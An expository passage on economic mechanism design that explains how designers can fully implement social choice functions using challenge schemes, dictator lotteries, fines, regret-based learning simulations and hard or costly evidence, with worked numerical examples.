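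An involuntary procedure probably most helps an agent who doesn't understand the table. To object by choice, he must notice that the report is false, find the test and work out that it is worth more to him than the reported outcome. If the designer asks only for his type, he can answer truthfully without taking these steps, and by the lemma he gets the best entry available to him. He still has to believe that honesty is safe. If he is confused, he will probably say nothing under a voluntary procedure, which may let a lie survive, whereas under an involuntary one he may give the wrong type, which can overturn a true report.

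Banerjee and colleagues simulated agents who learn from past rounds instead of reasoning about the rules. A buyer and a seller played the 2025 mechanism repeatedly, knowing nothing about each other's preferences. After each round, each calculated how much more it would have earned on average by always sending a different message, and then chose messages with a high "regret" more often. They settled on the truth after about 200 rounds, whereas they typically needed 2,500 or more with the 2022 mechanism. This is encouraging for parties who deal with each other constantly, but the state stayed the same in every round, and two firms that sign a single contract don't get this practice.

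### What the designer has to know

The designer can have less to check when challenges are voluntary. In Maskin's mechanism, she only has to screen out false objections. She doesn't need to check that, in the true state, a dissenter prefers the outcome he requests, because he would not have requested it otherwise.

The designer must do both parts to derive a challenge from a type report, so she needs a list of every type each agent might have. Suppose agent 2 values *a* at 10 and *b* at 7, and she left that type out. He then has no truthful answer to give. Against a report of state 1, he will claim to be type 2 because "*b* plus 4" is worth 11 to him, even if the designer would have wanted *a*.

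She must also know which types can occur together. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents whose preferences always change in the same way. A report that only one agent's preferences have changed describes an impossible state, so the plan specifies no outcome for it.

Even with a complete list, some entries may be impossible to fill. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation, the good is worth 20 or 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 8 or 2. The plan is to trade one unit, for 6 if the value and cost are both low and for 10 otherwise. They simulate the state in which the value is 12 and the cost is 8, and show that someone can challenge each false report. For instance, if the buyer and seller both report that the value and cost are low, the seller loses 2 on the sale. The scheme lets the seller sell half a unit for 3 instead, which reduces the loss to 1. A seller whose cost was 2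 would refuse, because selling half a unit would cut the profit from 4 to 2.

The plan fails in a state that the simulation did not cover. Suppose the value is 20 and the cost is 2, but the buyer and seller again report that both are low, so the price is 6 instead of 10. The seller's type matches the report, so only the buyer could challenge it. A test that offers the buyer *q* units for a total price of *p* must satisfy 20*q* − *p* > 14 and 12*q* − *p* ≤ 6. Together, these require *q* > 1, but the plan's environment allows at most one unit. No such test exists, so the plan as a whole violates Maskin monotonicity, and the successful simulation does not show whether the parties would reach the right price in this state.

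The list of types need not be finite, however. In a longer version of their paper, Chen and colleagues allow a continuous range of states, as long as preferences and the plan also vary continuously. They use this result to cover the case of a designer who knows how agents rank the options in each state but not how strongly they prefer one to another. She can still achieve full implementation if the plan satisfies a related condition called ordinal almost monotonicity. Her mechanism then has infinitely many messages, but it avoids integer games and every agent always has a best reply.

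## A finite mechanism in which the wanted outcome is the only equilibrium outcome

A challenge scheme specifies what the designer does when an agent's type contradicts a report. She also needs rules for reports that contradict each other, and a way to get agents to report their true types even when the scheme leaves them indifferent. Chen and colleagues' 2022 mechanism adds both with finitely many messages, so it needs no integer game.

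### The reports and the outcome

Each agent *i* submits two reports without seeing anyone else's. In his type report, *tᵢ*, he names his own type. In his state report, *Rᵢ*, he names the type of every agent, including himself, and *Rᵢ*(*j*) is the type he names for agent *j*. An agent can contradict himself, so *tᵢ* and *Rᵢ*(*i*) may differ.

The designer then picks two agents *i* and *j* at random and uses *j*'s type report to check *i*'s state report. Every ordered pair is equally likely. As before, *x*(*r*, *t*) is the challenge scheme's entry for a report of state *r* and a claim of type *t*. The outcome depends on which of three cases applies:

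1. If *Rᵢ* is a possible state, *Rⱼ* is the same, and *j* does not challenge it, she chooses *f*(*Rᵢ*).
2. If *Rᵢ* is a combination of types that cannot occur, she runs the dictator lottery of *i* or of *j*, each with probability one half.
3. Otherwise, she runs one of those two dictator lotteries with a small probability *ε*, and chooses *x*(*Rᵢ*, *tⱼ*) with probability 1 − *ε*.

Dictator lotteries come from *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992). Each agent has a menu with one lottery *yᵢ*(*t*) for each of his possible types. He selects a lottery by reporting a type, and he strictly prefers the one for his true type to all the others. Chen and colleagues also charge every agent a fixed sum whenever the designer runs one of these lotteries, so that every agent is worse off than under any ordinary outcome or test allocation.

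Agents therefore prefer to avoid the lotteries, but an agent who thinks one might occur wants to have named his true type. If the best challenge scheme leaves an agent indifferent between honesty and lying, even a small chance of a lottery makes him strictly prefer honesty. The designer has to keep *ε* small enough that an agent who gains from a challenge still gains after the lottery is mixed in.

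### The payments

Payments deal with disagreements between state reports. For each pair of agents, the rules specify two transfers to agent *i*:

| Transfer | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| *τ*¹ᵢⱼ | 0 | *Rᵢ*(*j*) = *Rⱼ*(*j*) |
| | *η* | *Rᵢ*(*j*) ≠ *Rⱼ*(*j*) and *Rᵢ*(*j*) = *tⱼ* |
| | −*η* | *Rᵢ*(*j*) ≠ *Rⱼ*(*j*) and *Rᵢ*(*j*) ≠ *tⱼ* |
| *τ*²ᵢⱼ | 0 | *Rᵢ*(*i*) = *Rⱼ*(*i*) |
| | −*η* | *Rᵢ*(*i*) ≠ *Rⱼ*(*i*) |

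Agent *i*'s total payment *τᵢ*(*m*) is the sum of both transfers over all other agents *j*. The amount *η* is larger than anything an agent could gain from a change in the outcome.

If the state reports of *i* and *j* disagree about *j*'s type, *j* pays a fine of *η*. Agent *i* receives the fine if his state report about *j*'s type matches *j*'s own type report. If it doesn't, *i* also pays *η*, and the designer keeps both fines. An agent's type report never affects his own payment, so he has no monetary reason to distort it.

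Chen and colleagues' main theorem applies to two or more agents, a finite set of states, and a designer who can use lotteries and money. Under these conditions, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function in mixed-strategy Nash equilibria if and only if the function satisfies Maskin monotonicity. "Implement" has the demanding meaning defined at the start, which covers mixed equilibria and allows no payments in equilibrium.

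### A shared lie in the two-option example

Suppose the true state is 2, where the designer wants *b*, but both agents would like her to believe it is state 1 and choose *a*. Agent 1 values *a* at 10 and *b* at 5, and agent 2 values them at 10 and 8. Agent 1 has only one type, so a state report is in effect a claim about agent 2. Let *ε* be 0.1 and *η* be 10.

Agent 2's menu could offer *a* at a charge of 4 to type 1, and *b* to type 2. Type 1 values these entries at 6 and 4, and type 2 values them at 6 and 8, so each type prefers its own entry. Without a charge, lotteries between *a* and *b* could not separate the types, because both prefer *a*. Agent 1's menu contains only *a*. Whenever the designer runs a dictator lottery, both agents pay a further 7.

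The table starts with the shared lie and changes one report at a time. Payoffs are averages over the designer's random choices and include the payments.

| Agent 2's type report | Agent 1's state report | Agent 2's state report | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type 1 | state 1 | state 1 | 10 | 10 |
| type 2 | state 1 | state 1 | 7.28 | 10.50 |
| type 2 | state 2 | state 1 | 16.80 | −1.70 |
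| type 2 | state 2 | state 2 | 5 | 8 |

In the top row, agent 2 supports the lie in both of his reports, but he can do better by naming his true type. Half the time, the designer uses the type he named to check agent 1's report, finds a challenge, and applies "*b* plus 4" with probability 0.9 and a dictator lottery with probability 0.1. Agent 2 values this at 11 on average, compared with 10 for *a*. The rest of the time the designer still chooses *a*, so he gains half a unit overall.

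Once agent 2 reports his true type, agent 1 no longer wants to report state 1. If agent 1 switches to state 2, his report disagrees with agent 2's state report but matches agent 2's type report, so agent 2 has to pay him 10. He loses only about half a unit from the resulting change in the outcome.

Agent 2 is now paying 10 because his state report still describes him as type 1. He can avoid this payment by reporting state 2. All the reports then agree, nobody challenges, and the designer chooses *b* without collecting or paying anything.

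Neither agent wants to change anything in the bottom row. An agent who went back to reporting state 1 would pay 10. If agent 2 claimed to be type 1, he would risk getting "*a* minus 4", which he values at 6, in place of *b*. Both agents were better off in the top row, but they cannot stay there without an agreement that binds agent 2 to lie about his type. The agents submit everything at once, so nobody makes these changes in turn. Every row except the last fails to be an equilibrium because of the change that leads to the next row.

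### Why no other equilibrium gives a wrong outcome

The example follows one lie, but the theorem has to cover every equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise. Chen and colleagues' proof starts with the type reports. If an agent's message misstates his type and has any chance of facing a challenge or a conflicting state report, he does strictly better by reporting his true type. In equilibrium, then, an agent can lie about his type only in messages that have no chance of facing either.

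Honest type reports also force honest state reports. Suppose agent *j* always names his true type in his type report, and agent *i* must describe *j* in his own state report. If *j*'s state report is truthful about himself, *i* avoids a fine of *η* by telling the truth. If *j*'s state report is false about himself, *i* earns *η* by telling the truth, whereas a lie earns him nothing or costs him *η*. In both cases *i* gains at least *η* by telling the truth rather than lying, which outweighs any effect on the outcome. Once all the others describe *j* truthfully, *j* must do the same or pay a fine for each of them.

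All the state reports therefore agree. If everyone always names his true type, all the state reports are true. If some agent *i* sometimes lies about his type, the others must agree with him whenever he lies. They randomise independently of him, so they must always report a single state *r*. Agent *i* must then always report his own type as it is in *r*. If he ever described someone else differently from *r*, the others would face a possible dictator lottery whatever they sent, so they would always name their true types. He would then have to describe them truthfully every time, so his description could not vary, which is a contradiction. He therefore always reports *r* too.

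Nobody challenges *r* either. A challenge would expose all the agents to the dictator lotteries, which would make all the type reports true and then all the state reports true. But an agent who names his true type never challenges a true report. If *f*(*r*) were the wrong outcome, then by Maskin monotonicity, some agent would have a test allocation against *r*, which he could obtain just by naming his true type. So *f*(*r*) must be the right outcome.

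This argument does not show that *r* is the true state. Take the third state from the earlier example, in which agent 2 values *a* at 10 and *b* at 9 and the designer again wants *b*. If both agents report state 2 and agent 2 claims to be type 2, no test allocation exposes them, and they can tell this lie in equilibrium. The lie does not harm a designer who only wants the right option, since she chooses *b* anyway. A designer who wants to know the state for its own sake would need a plan with a different outcome in every state, and that plan would have to satisfy Maskin monotonicity.

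### Abreu and Matsushima's approach

Abreu and Matsushima had already avoided integer games in 1992 by accepting a small chance of a wrong outcome. In virtual implementation, the designer chooses a margin, however small, and fully implements a plan whose outcome probabilities are within that margin of the ones she wants. With three or more agents and very weak assumptions about preferences, she can do this for any social choice function, including those that fail Maskin monotonicity.

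The dictator lotteries explain why a small margin makes a large difference. The reverse plan, with *b* in state 1 and *a* in state 2, has no test allocation. But the designer could follow it 99 per cent of the time and otherwise give agent 2 the entry for his type from the menu above. If the agents then report state 1 when the state is 2, agent 2 would like to keep the 99 per cent chance of *b* but exchange type 1's entry for type 2's. He gains 0.02 from this exchange if he is type 2 and loses 0.02 if he is type 1. It is therefore a valid test allocation, and the altered plan satisfies Maskin monotonicity, unlike the original.

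Abreu and Matsushima also require agents to reason differently. A strategy is strictly dominated if another is better whatever the other players do. Agents discard such strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and continue until only the wanted outcome is left.

In *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, Sefton and Yavaş (1996) illustrate this with two players who each choose red or blue. Each earns 480 if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. To get both to choose blue, a planner can split the game into eight pieces. Each player submits a list of eight colours, one per piece, and each piece pays an eighth of the original amounts. The player whose list turns red earlier pays a fine of 90, and if the lists turn red at the same point, both players pay it.

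Red is a dominated choice for the first colour on the list. If the other player starts with red, starting with red too earns 60 but incurs the fine of 90, so blue is better. If the other player starts with blue, red earns nothing and incurs the fine, while blue earns 30 and at worst postpones the fine. When both players realise this, the same argument applies to the second position, and so on down the list. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, prove that in a similar game the fine only has to exceed what one piece pays when both players make the unwanted choice. With 100 pieces in the red and blue game, any fine above 4.80 would be enough.

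Abreu and Matsushima apply the same method to learn a state from agents' reports. The agents report the state many times, and each round determines a small share of the outcome. Whoever misreports the state first pays a small fine.

A smaller fine requires more pieces, and so a longer chain of reasoning. The economists Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal objected that people would not follow such a long chain, and would choose red because it is the obvious way to earn more. Abreu and Matsushima disagreed, but in Sefton and Yavaş's experiments most players stopped after three or four steps.

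In *Exact Implementation* (1994), Abreu and Matsushima removed the chance of a wrong outcome. Their mechanism implements any social choice function exactly, using arbitrarily small fines, when there are three or more players. The exact result also requires players to discard weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers fewer plans than the 1994 result, because it requires Maskin monotonicity. However, it achieves the exact outcome in every Nash equilibrium, works with two agents, and doesn't rely on agents to discard weakly dominated strategies. The restriction is also less of a drawback than it may seem. Chen and colleagues point out that when the 1994 result is applied to a plan that fails Maskin monotonicity, it cannot be robust to slight doubts about the state.

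### What the theorem assumes

The designer needs money as well as lotteries. Matthew Jackson gives an example, with four options and two states, of a plan that finite mechanisms cannot implement without money. In the second state, the designer wants an option that both agents rank at the bottom. Chen and colleagues retrace his argument that every finite mechanism that handles the pure equilibria correctly contains a smaller game in which, whatever message one agent sends, the other has a message that leads to one of the two better options. That smaller game has a mixed equilibrium in which a better option sometimes results. It remains an equilibrium of the full mechanism because the agents cannot gain by moving to the bottom options. Arbitrarily small fines are enough to eliminate this equilibrium.

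Agents must also value a lottery only by its average payoff. Honesty spreads between agents only if the state is common knowledge, which is the baseline assumption. In the example, agent 1 switches to state 2 because he knows agent 2's type and expects agent 2 to name it.

The fines in the basic mechanism may be large, since *η* has to exceed anything an agent could gain from the outcome. With three or more agents, Chen and colleagues make the fines as small as the designer likes by using Abreu and Matsushima's repeated reports. If nobody can gain more than 10 from the outcome, and each of 100 state reports decides a hundredth of it, a lie in one report gains at most 0.1. A fine slightly above 0.1 on the first agent to depart from his earlier report is enough to deter it. This version requires test allocations that use lotteries but no money, so it doesn't apply to the two-option example,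 where both of agent 2's types prefer *a* to any lottery between *a* and *b*, and only a payment can make type 2 object. Part of Glazer and Rosenthal's objection may also apply to this version, since agents must again reason through a long series of reports.

Chen and colleagues use their extension to a continuous range of states to answer the criticism that the result in *Exact Implementation* depended on a finite list of possible strengths of preference.

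The mechanism still works approximately when common knowledge is slightly imperfect. Suppose each agent sees only a private signal of the state, and the signals are almost always correct. Chen and colleagues prove that as the probability of error goes to zero, the outcomes of all the equilibria approach the ones the designer wants. This is because any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the game without errors, and all equilibria of that game have the right outcome.

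Mixed equilibria matter even to a designer who doubts that people randomise deliberately. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that when players are slightly unsure of each other's preferences, their non-random choices can look to an outsider like a mixed equilibrium. A designer who ignored bad mixed equilibria could therefore encounter them as soon as she allowed for such doubts. Chen and colleagues' result covers only small departures from common knowledge, and it doesn't specify how small they must be for a given mechanism.

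### Agents who learn instead of reasoning

The 2025 mechanism by Banerjee and colleagues is designed for correlated equilibrium, in which agents' choices may depend on linked private signals. Each agent sees only his own signal and can't gain by changing how he responds to it. Drivers who stop at red and go at green are an example. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and there can be others, so a designer who wants the right outcome in all correlated equilibria has more to rule out. Banerjee and colleagues prove that she can achieve this if and only if her plan satisfies Maskin monotonicity.

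Their interest in this concept comes from Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who showed in 2000 that if players follow a simple rule of learning from regret, the pattern of their play over many rounds approaches the set of correlated equilibria, although they never calculate one. No comparably simple rule reliably leads to Nash equilibrium. If every correlated equilibrium has the right outcome, agents who learn in this way should reach that outcome most of the time.

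The 2022 proof doesn't extend directly to this setting. It uses the inference that if one agent's message always meets agreement from the others, they must report the same state whatever he sends. This inference holds only if they randomise independently of him.

Banerjee and colleagues therefore fine an agent 2*η* whenever another agent's type report challenges his state report, instead of comparing state reports with each other. In the two-option example, agent 1 would pay 20 for joining the lie about state 1 if agent 2 named his true type. Agent 1 would save the 20 by reporting state 2, while losing less than 10 on the outcome and at most 10 through another fine. The self-challenges described earlier deal with agent 2's own state report.

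In the trading simulation described earlier, the buyer's dictator menu offers the good for 15 to a buyer who claims the high value of 20, and no trade to one who claims 12. The seller's menu lets a seller who claims the low cost of 2 sell at 4, and offers no trade to one who claims 8. Each type prefers its own entry. For instance, a buyer with the high value gains 5 by buying at 15, while one with the low value would lose 3.

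Both traders begin by choosing among all their messages at random. A trader's regret about a message *m*′ after *T* rounds is

*Rᵀ*(*m*′) = (1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*(*m*′, others' messages in round *t*) − *u*(what it sent, others' messages in round *t*)].

The trader then chooses each message that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. To do this, it must know the rules, its own preferences and what the other trader sent.

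Banerjee and colleagues ran the same learning rule on both the 2022 mechanism and a variant of it in the spirit of Abreu and Matsushima, in which a dictator lottery always has a small chance of occurring. The fines were on the same scale in all three.

| Mechanism | Rounds until truthful play | Payments along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 mechanism | about 200 | lowest of the three |
| 2022 mechanism | typically 2,500 or more | significantly higher |
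| 2022 mechanism with lotteries always possible | about 5,000 | larger than the gains from trade |

The size of the game doesn't explain the difference, because the 2022 mechanism gives each trader only 8 messages, from two types and four states, while the 2025 mechanism gives at least 16. In the slowest mechanism, the lotteries still generate payments after the traders have learned to tell the truth.

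The simulation supports the theorem less than it appears to, because its learning rule differs from the one in Hart and Mas-Colell's guarantee. Their guarantee applies to a learner that considers each message it has sent and compares its results with what it would have got by sending another message in just those rounds. The formula above instead compares the learner's past results with what it would have got by sending one message in every round. Learners who follow this formula are guaranteed only to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is larger than the set of correlated equilibria, and Banerjee and colleagues' theorem does not cover the additional ones. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that these learners will reach the truth, though the traders did in the state that was tried, so the rule may work well in practice.

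## Challenges backed by evidence

A challenge scheme cannot help a designer when each agent's preferences are the same in every state, as with the firm and the supplier in the lawsuit. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give other examples. Departments that compete for a fixed budget all want more money, regardless of which could use it best. Members of a public commission may favour projects near their homes even when other projects have more merit. In such cases the designer needs something else that changes with the state, such as the documents the agents can produce.

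### What a document proves

Hard evidence is evidence that an agent can produce in some states but not in others. Ben-Porath and Lipman represent each piece of evidence by the set of states in which it exists. If an inspection report exists only in states 2 and 3, producing it proves that the true state is one of those two and refutes state 1. Agents can produce only evidence that exists in the true state, so nobody can refute the true state.

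Evidence can often prove a claim but not its opposite. Someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece, but someone who can't play can only make random noises, which don't prove inability because a good pianist could make them too.

A plan is measurable if it prescribes different outcomes in two states only when at least one agent has different evidence in them. If agents' preferences are the same in every state, a designer can fully implement only measurable plans, because agents with the same evidence in two states play the same game in both. A plan can be measurable even if some states can't be proved. For example, a plan that treats pianists and non-pianists differently is measurable, although only pianists can prove what they are.

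The designer cannot order agents to hand over their evidence, because she doesn't know whether it exists. If she fined everyone who failed to present evidence, she would also fine the agents who have none.

### Lies sorted by who can refute them

In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee and colleagues consider a government deciding on a development project. It wants to allow the project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium, and scrap it if the threat is high. It consults a building firm, which always wants the largest project, and an environmental organisation, which always wants the smallest. Both know how serious the threat is. Their evidence is the environmental damage they have discovered, which can rule out lower levels of threat but not higher ones. The table shows the most that each can prove.

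| | Threat is low | Threat is medium | Threat is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | nothing | not low | high |
| **Organisation** | nothing | nothing | high |

Banerjee and colleagues sort all lies into those that others can refute, those that only the liar can refute, and those that nobody can refute. Suppose the threat is medium. If the organisation claims that it is low, the firm can refute the claim. If the firm claims that it is low, only the firm holds the document that refutes the claim. If either claims that the threat is high, nobody can refute it.

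Missing evidence can reveal a lie that nobody can refute. If the threat really were high, both agents could prove it, but neither can. In general, if no evidence in the true state *s* refutes a claim of *r*, then every document that exists in *s* also exists in *r*. Since some agent's evidence differs between the two states, that agent must have a document in *r* that is missing in *s*. The designer can look for this document, but its absence might also mean that someone is hiding it, so she has to give the agents a reason to submit everything they have.

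### Four fines

Two agents each claim a state and submit evidence, without seeing what the other does. The government picks one agent in advance and follows that agent's claim, and it uses fines to keep both honest.

There are *n* agents. Agent *i* claims that the state is *sᵢ*, and *Eᵢ* is the set of states that *i*'s evidence leaves possible. *E\*ᵢ*(*s*) is the set that would remain possible if *i* submitted all the evidence it has in state *s*. Agent *j* supports a claim of *s* if *Eⱼ* ⊆ *E\*ⱼ*(*s*), meaning that *j*'s evidence rules out every state that *j* could rule out if *s* were true. Money is scaled so that each agent gains less than 1 from any change in the outcome. Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism charges agent *i* as follows.

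| Fine | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 2*n* + 1, paid to *j* | *sᵢ* ∉ *Eⱼ* and *sⱼ* ∈ *Eᵢ* |
| Support | *n* | *Eⱼ* ⊈ *E\*ⱼ*(*sᵢ*) for some agent *j*, including *i* |
| Mismatch | 1 for each such *j* | *E\*ᵢ*(*sᵢ*) ≠ *E\*ᵢ*(*sⱼ*) |
| Withholding | number of states in *Eᵢ* ÷ number of possible states | *Eⱼ* ⊈ *E\*ⱼ*(*sₖ*) for some agents *j* and *k* |

An agent pays the refutation fine to anyone who refutes its claim, unless it also refutes that agent's claim. It pays the support fine if someone fails to support its claim, and the mismatch fine if its claim and another agent's imply different evidence for it. Everyone pays the withholding fine if any claim lacks support, but agents whose evidence rules out more pay less.

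With two agents and three states, the refutation fine is 5, the support fine is 2 and the mismatch fine is 1. The withholding fine is one third for each state that the agent's evidence leaves possible. If the threat is medium and one agent lies while the other is honest, the liar pays these amounts.

| Lie | Refutation | Support | Mismatch | Withholding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation claims "low" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
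| Organisation claims "high" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Firm claims "low" and hides its document | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Firm claims "low" and submits its document | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The firm's document refutes the organisation's claim of "low". It neither refutes nor supports "high", because the firm could prove more than "not low" if the threat were high. The organisation therefore pays 2 for the lack of support, 1 for the mismatch and 1 for its own empty submission.

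The firm loses less by claiming "low" because nobody else can refute that claim. The claim still conflicts with the organisation's claim of "medium", since the two imply different evidence for the firm. An agent loses at least 1 from any lie in the table, which is more than it can gain from the outcome, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

### How the firm's own evidence exposes its claim

The government must also rule out the equilibrium in which both agents claim "low" and the firm hides its document. The next table starts from this shared lie and changes one thing at a time.

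| Firm's claim | Firm's evidence | Organisation's claim | Payment to firm | Payment to organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | nothing | low | 0 | 0 |
| low | not low | low | 5 | −5 |
| low | not low | medium | −1 | 0 |
| medium | not low | medium | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the firm gets the project it wants and nobody pays a fine. But the firm can collect 5 from the organisation by submitting the document, without changing its own claim. The organisation then does better to claim "medium", which the document supports. The firm's claim now doesn't fit its own evidence, so it claims "medium" too to avoid the mismatch fine.

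In the second row, the firm has refuted its own claim as well as the organisation's, but it pays no fine for contradicting itself. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that this seems odd. However, such a fine could give the firm a reason to hide the document, and the other checks work only once the designer has the evidence.

If both agents instead claim "high", each pays the support fine of 2, because neither can produce the proof. This fine alone does not make them honest. If the firm hid its document, a claim of "medium" would lack support too, so the organisation would still pay 2 even if it switched to the truth. The withholding fine solves this problem, because the firm can reduce it from 1 to 2/3 by submitting the document. Once the document is submitted, the organisation can save 1 by switching to "medium", which is more than it can lose from the outcome.

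The firm doesn't want to prove that the threat isn't low, because claiming "low" would get it the largest project. But it submits the document to save a third of a unit, and the document then counts as an involuntary challenge to any claim of "low", including the firm's own. Under these rules, an agent never loses by submitting more evidence, so it doesn't need to work out whose claim the evidence will contradict. However, the incentive here is only a third of a unit, which a modest threat of reprisal could outweigh.

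Banerjee and colleagues prove that with two or more agents, this mechanism fully implements every measurable plan, whatever the agents' preferences and even counting mixed equilibria. The proof rules out lies in stages. An agent with evidence against another's claim always gains by submitting it, so nobody tells a lie that others can refute. Lies that nobody can refute fail because they lack support. The only claims left are the truth and lies that only the liar can refute. At that point, any agent who hides evidence leaves the other agents' claims without support, so all agents submit all their evidence, and the mismatch fine removes the remaining lies.

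### What the mechanism requires

The designer needs to know which documents each agent would have in each state, and the most that anyone could gain from a change in the outcome. If the gains have no upper limit, no fine is certain to be large enough. She doesn't need a list of the agents' possible preferences, as she does for a challenge scheme.

The fines are also large. In the lawsuit, where 100 is at stake, a party would pay just over 500 if the other party refuted its claim. With three or more agents and a designer who can randomise, Banerjee and colleagues can make the fines as small as they like by using Abreu and Matsushima's repeated reports. Ben-Porath and Lipman had also achieved small fines with three or more agents, but their mechanism uses an integer game.

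The mechanism also assumes that every agent can present all its evidence at once. Suppose a supplier has delivered two batches of parts, and the court has time to examine only one part from the buyer. If both batches are defective, the buyer can show a bad part from either one. If only one batch is defective, the buyer can claim that both are and show a bad part from that batch. The court would see the same thing if both were defective and the buyer chose that part. The buyer's available evidence differs across the three states (only the first batch defective, only the second, or both), so a plan with three different awards is measurable, but the court cannot fully implement it. Kartik and Tercieux show that when agents cannot present everything, evidence may have to distinguish a state from a group of others taken together, as well as from each of them separately.

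Evidence can also make a contract less vulnerable to renegotiation. Banerjee and colleagues discuss an example by Eric Maskin and John Moore in which a seller can invest to make a good more valuable to the buyer, but a court cannot verify the investment. If the investment costs more than half the value it adds, no contract that survives renegotiation gives the seller a reason to make it. But if the seller can prove that she invested, the court can fine a buyer who refuses to trade and give her the money. She then has no reason to renegotiate, whereas she would have one if the contract fined them both.

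### Forged and costly evidence

Ben-Porath and Lipman use a mechanism with voluntary challenges that works even if agents can forge evidence at a small cost. Suppose that in the lawsuit only the firm can have evidence, and only if the parts are defective. The firm states whether the parts are defective, and the judge sets damages according to this claim. The supplier may challenge the claim, and the firm may then produce proof that the parts are defective. After a challenge, the firm pays a large fine *F*, plus a small amount *ε* if it produces no proof. The supplier receives *F* if the firm's response contradicts its claim, and pays *F* otherwise.

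The firm saves *ε* by producing the proof, so it does so whenever the proof exists. The supplier can predict this, so it challenges only false claims. Knowing this, the firm tells the truth. If a forgery costs more than *ε*, the firm has no reason to produce one.

The four-fine mechanism lacks this protection. If the firm in the environmental example could forge proof that the threat was high, it could refute the organisation's honest claim of "medium" and collect 5, so it would forge the proof whenever doing so cost less than 5.

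Genuine evidence can be expensive too. Banerjee and colleagues show that if the designer knows an upper limit on its cost, larger fines make the four-fine mechanism work for every measurable plan. The agents then bear the cost of submitting their evidence even in equilibrium.

Kartik and Tercieux treat the cost of evidence as a source of information. Suppose documenting damage to a site costs the firm 3 if the threat is medium and 8 if it is low, because damage is then harder to find. The government could offer the firm 5 for documents that contest a report of "low". The firm would gain 2 by contesting a false report and lose 3 by contesting a true one. The offer therefore works as a test allocation, even though the firm could produce the documents in either state.

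Their general condition, evidence monotonicity, adds these costs to Maskin monotonicity. Write *cᵢ*(*e*, *s*) for agent *i*'s cost of producing evidence *e* in state *s*. The designer first assigns each agent a piece of evidence *eᵢ*(*r*) that is among the cheapest for it in state *r*. For every false report *r* that would change the outcome in the true state *s*, there must then be an agent *i*, an outcome *x* and a piece of evidence *e* such that

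*uᵢ*(*x*, *r*) − *cᵢ*(*e*, *r*) ≤ *uᵢ*(*f*(*r*), *r*) − *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*(*r*), *r*) and

*uᵢ*(*x*, *s*) − *cᵢ*(*e*, *s*) > *uᵢ*(*f*(*r*), *s*) − *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*(*r*), *s*).

The condition is necessary if the designer wants agents to submit only their cheapest evidence in equilibrium. Kartik and Tercieux prove that it is also sufficient for pure equilibria if there are at least three agents and, for any outcome, at least two of them prefer a different one. Banerjee and colleagues use off-path transfers, which let them work with only two agents and no integer game, but they also cover only pure equilibria.

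The condition rules out some plausible plans. Suppose an employer wants to hire the ablest of several workers and pay that worker their full productivity. Education has no use in the job, but it costs abler workers less. Every worker's cheapest choice is no education, whatever their abilities. As with the piano, it is easier to prove an ability than the lack of one. If the workers overstate their abilities, nobody can expose them, because no signal is cheaper for less able workers.

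Kartik and Tercieux also show that a designer must be able to reward agents for their evidence. If the only agent who can refute a report already gets their best possible outcome from it, and the designer cannot pay that agent, the agent will withhold the evidence.

### A slight preference for honesty

A dislike of lying can replace documents. The designer can treat a signed statement of the state as evidence, where the signer suffers a small loss of utility *ε* if the statement is false and none if it is true. An agent who has joined in a lie then avoids this loss by signing a true statement instead, even if the outcome stays the same. Every plan therefore satisfies evidence monotonicity, which explains Kartik and Tercieux's earlier result that a small dislike of lying can be enough to implement any plan.

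*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) gives a much simpler rule that works with two agents. In the lawsuit, the judge sets damages from the firm's report alone. If the supplier's report differs, the firm pays 150 and the supplier pays nothing. The supplier's report affects neither the damages nor its own payments, so even a slight preference for honesty makes the truth its best report, whatever the firm reports. The firm can then gain at most 100 by lying and would lose 150, so it tells the truth too.

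The firm only has to realise that the supplier will be honest, whereas Abreu and Matsushima's mechanisms require long chains of reasoning. Kartik and colleagues add that the result is robust to small doubts about the state. However, the designer needs a way to punish one agent without making the other better or worse off.

That indifference is fragile in a lawsuit, where a supplier that would enjoy seeing the firm fined might prefer to lie. A supplier known for always writing "sound" would never pay damages, because the firm would also write "sound" to avoid the fine. A supplier that expects more lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to build this reputation, and a slight preference for honesty would not stop it.

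### Evidence that may not turn up

An agent who knows the truth may not find proof of it. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, assume that all the agents know the state but each finds evidence only with some probability, which depends on the state. Each agent sees only its own evidence.

In their example, a court wants to award low, medium or high damages to match the harm a plaintiff has suffered. The plaintiff may find a document that rules out low damages. She never finds it if the damages are low, finds it 60 per cent of the time if they are medium, and 40 per cent of the time if they are high. The defendant has no evidence.

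The probabilities differ in all three states, but the court still cannot award different amounts for medium and high damages. If the damages are medium, the plaintiff can claim that they are high and hide the document one time in three when she has it. The court then sees the document with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as when the damages are high. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. They prove that a designer can fully implement a plan, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if the plan prescribes the same outcome for two states whenever agents in one can perfectly imitate the other and no evidence can refute the lie.

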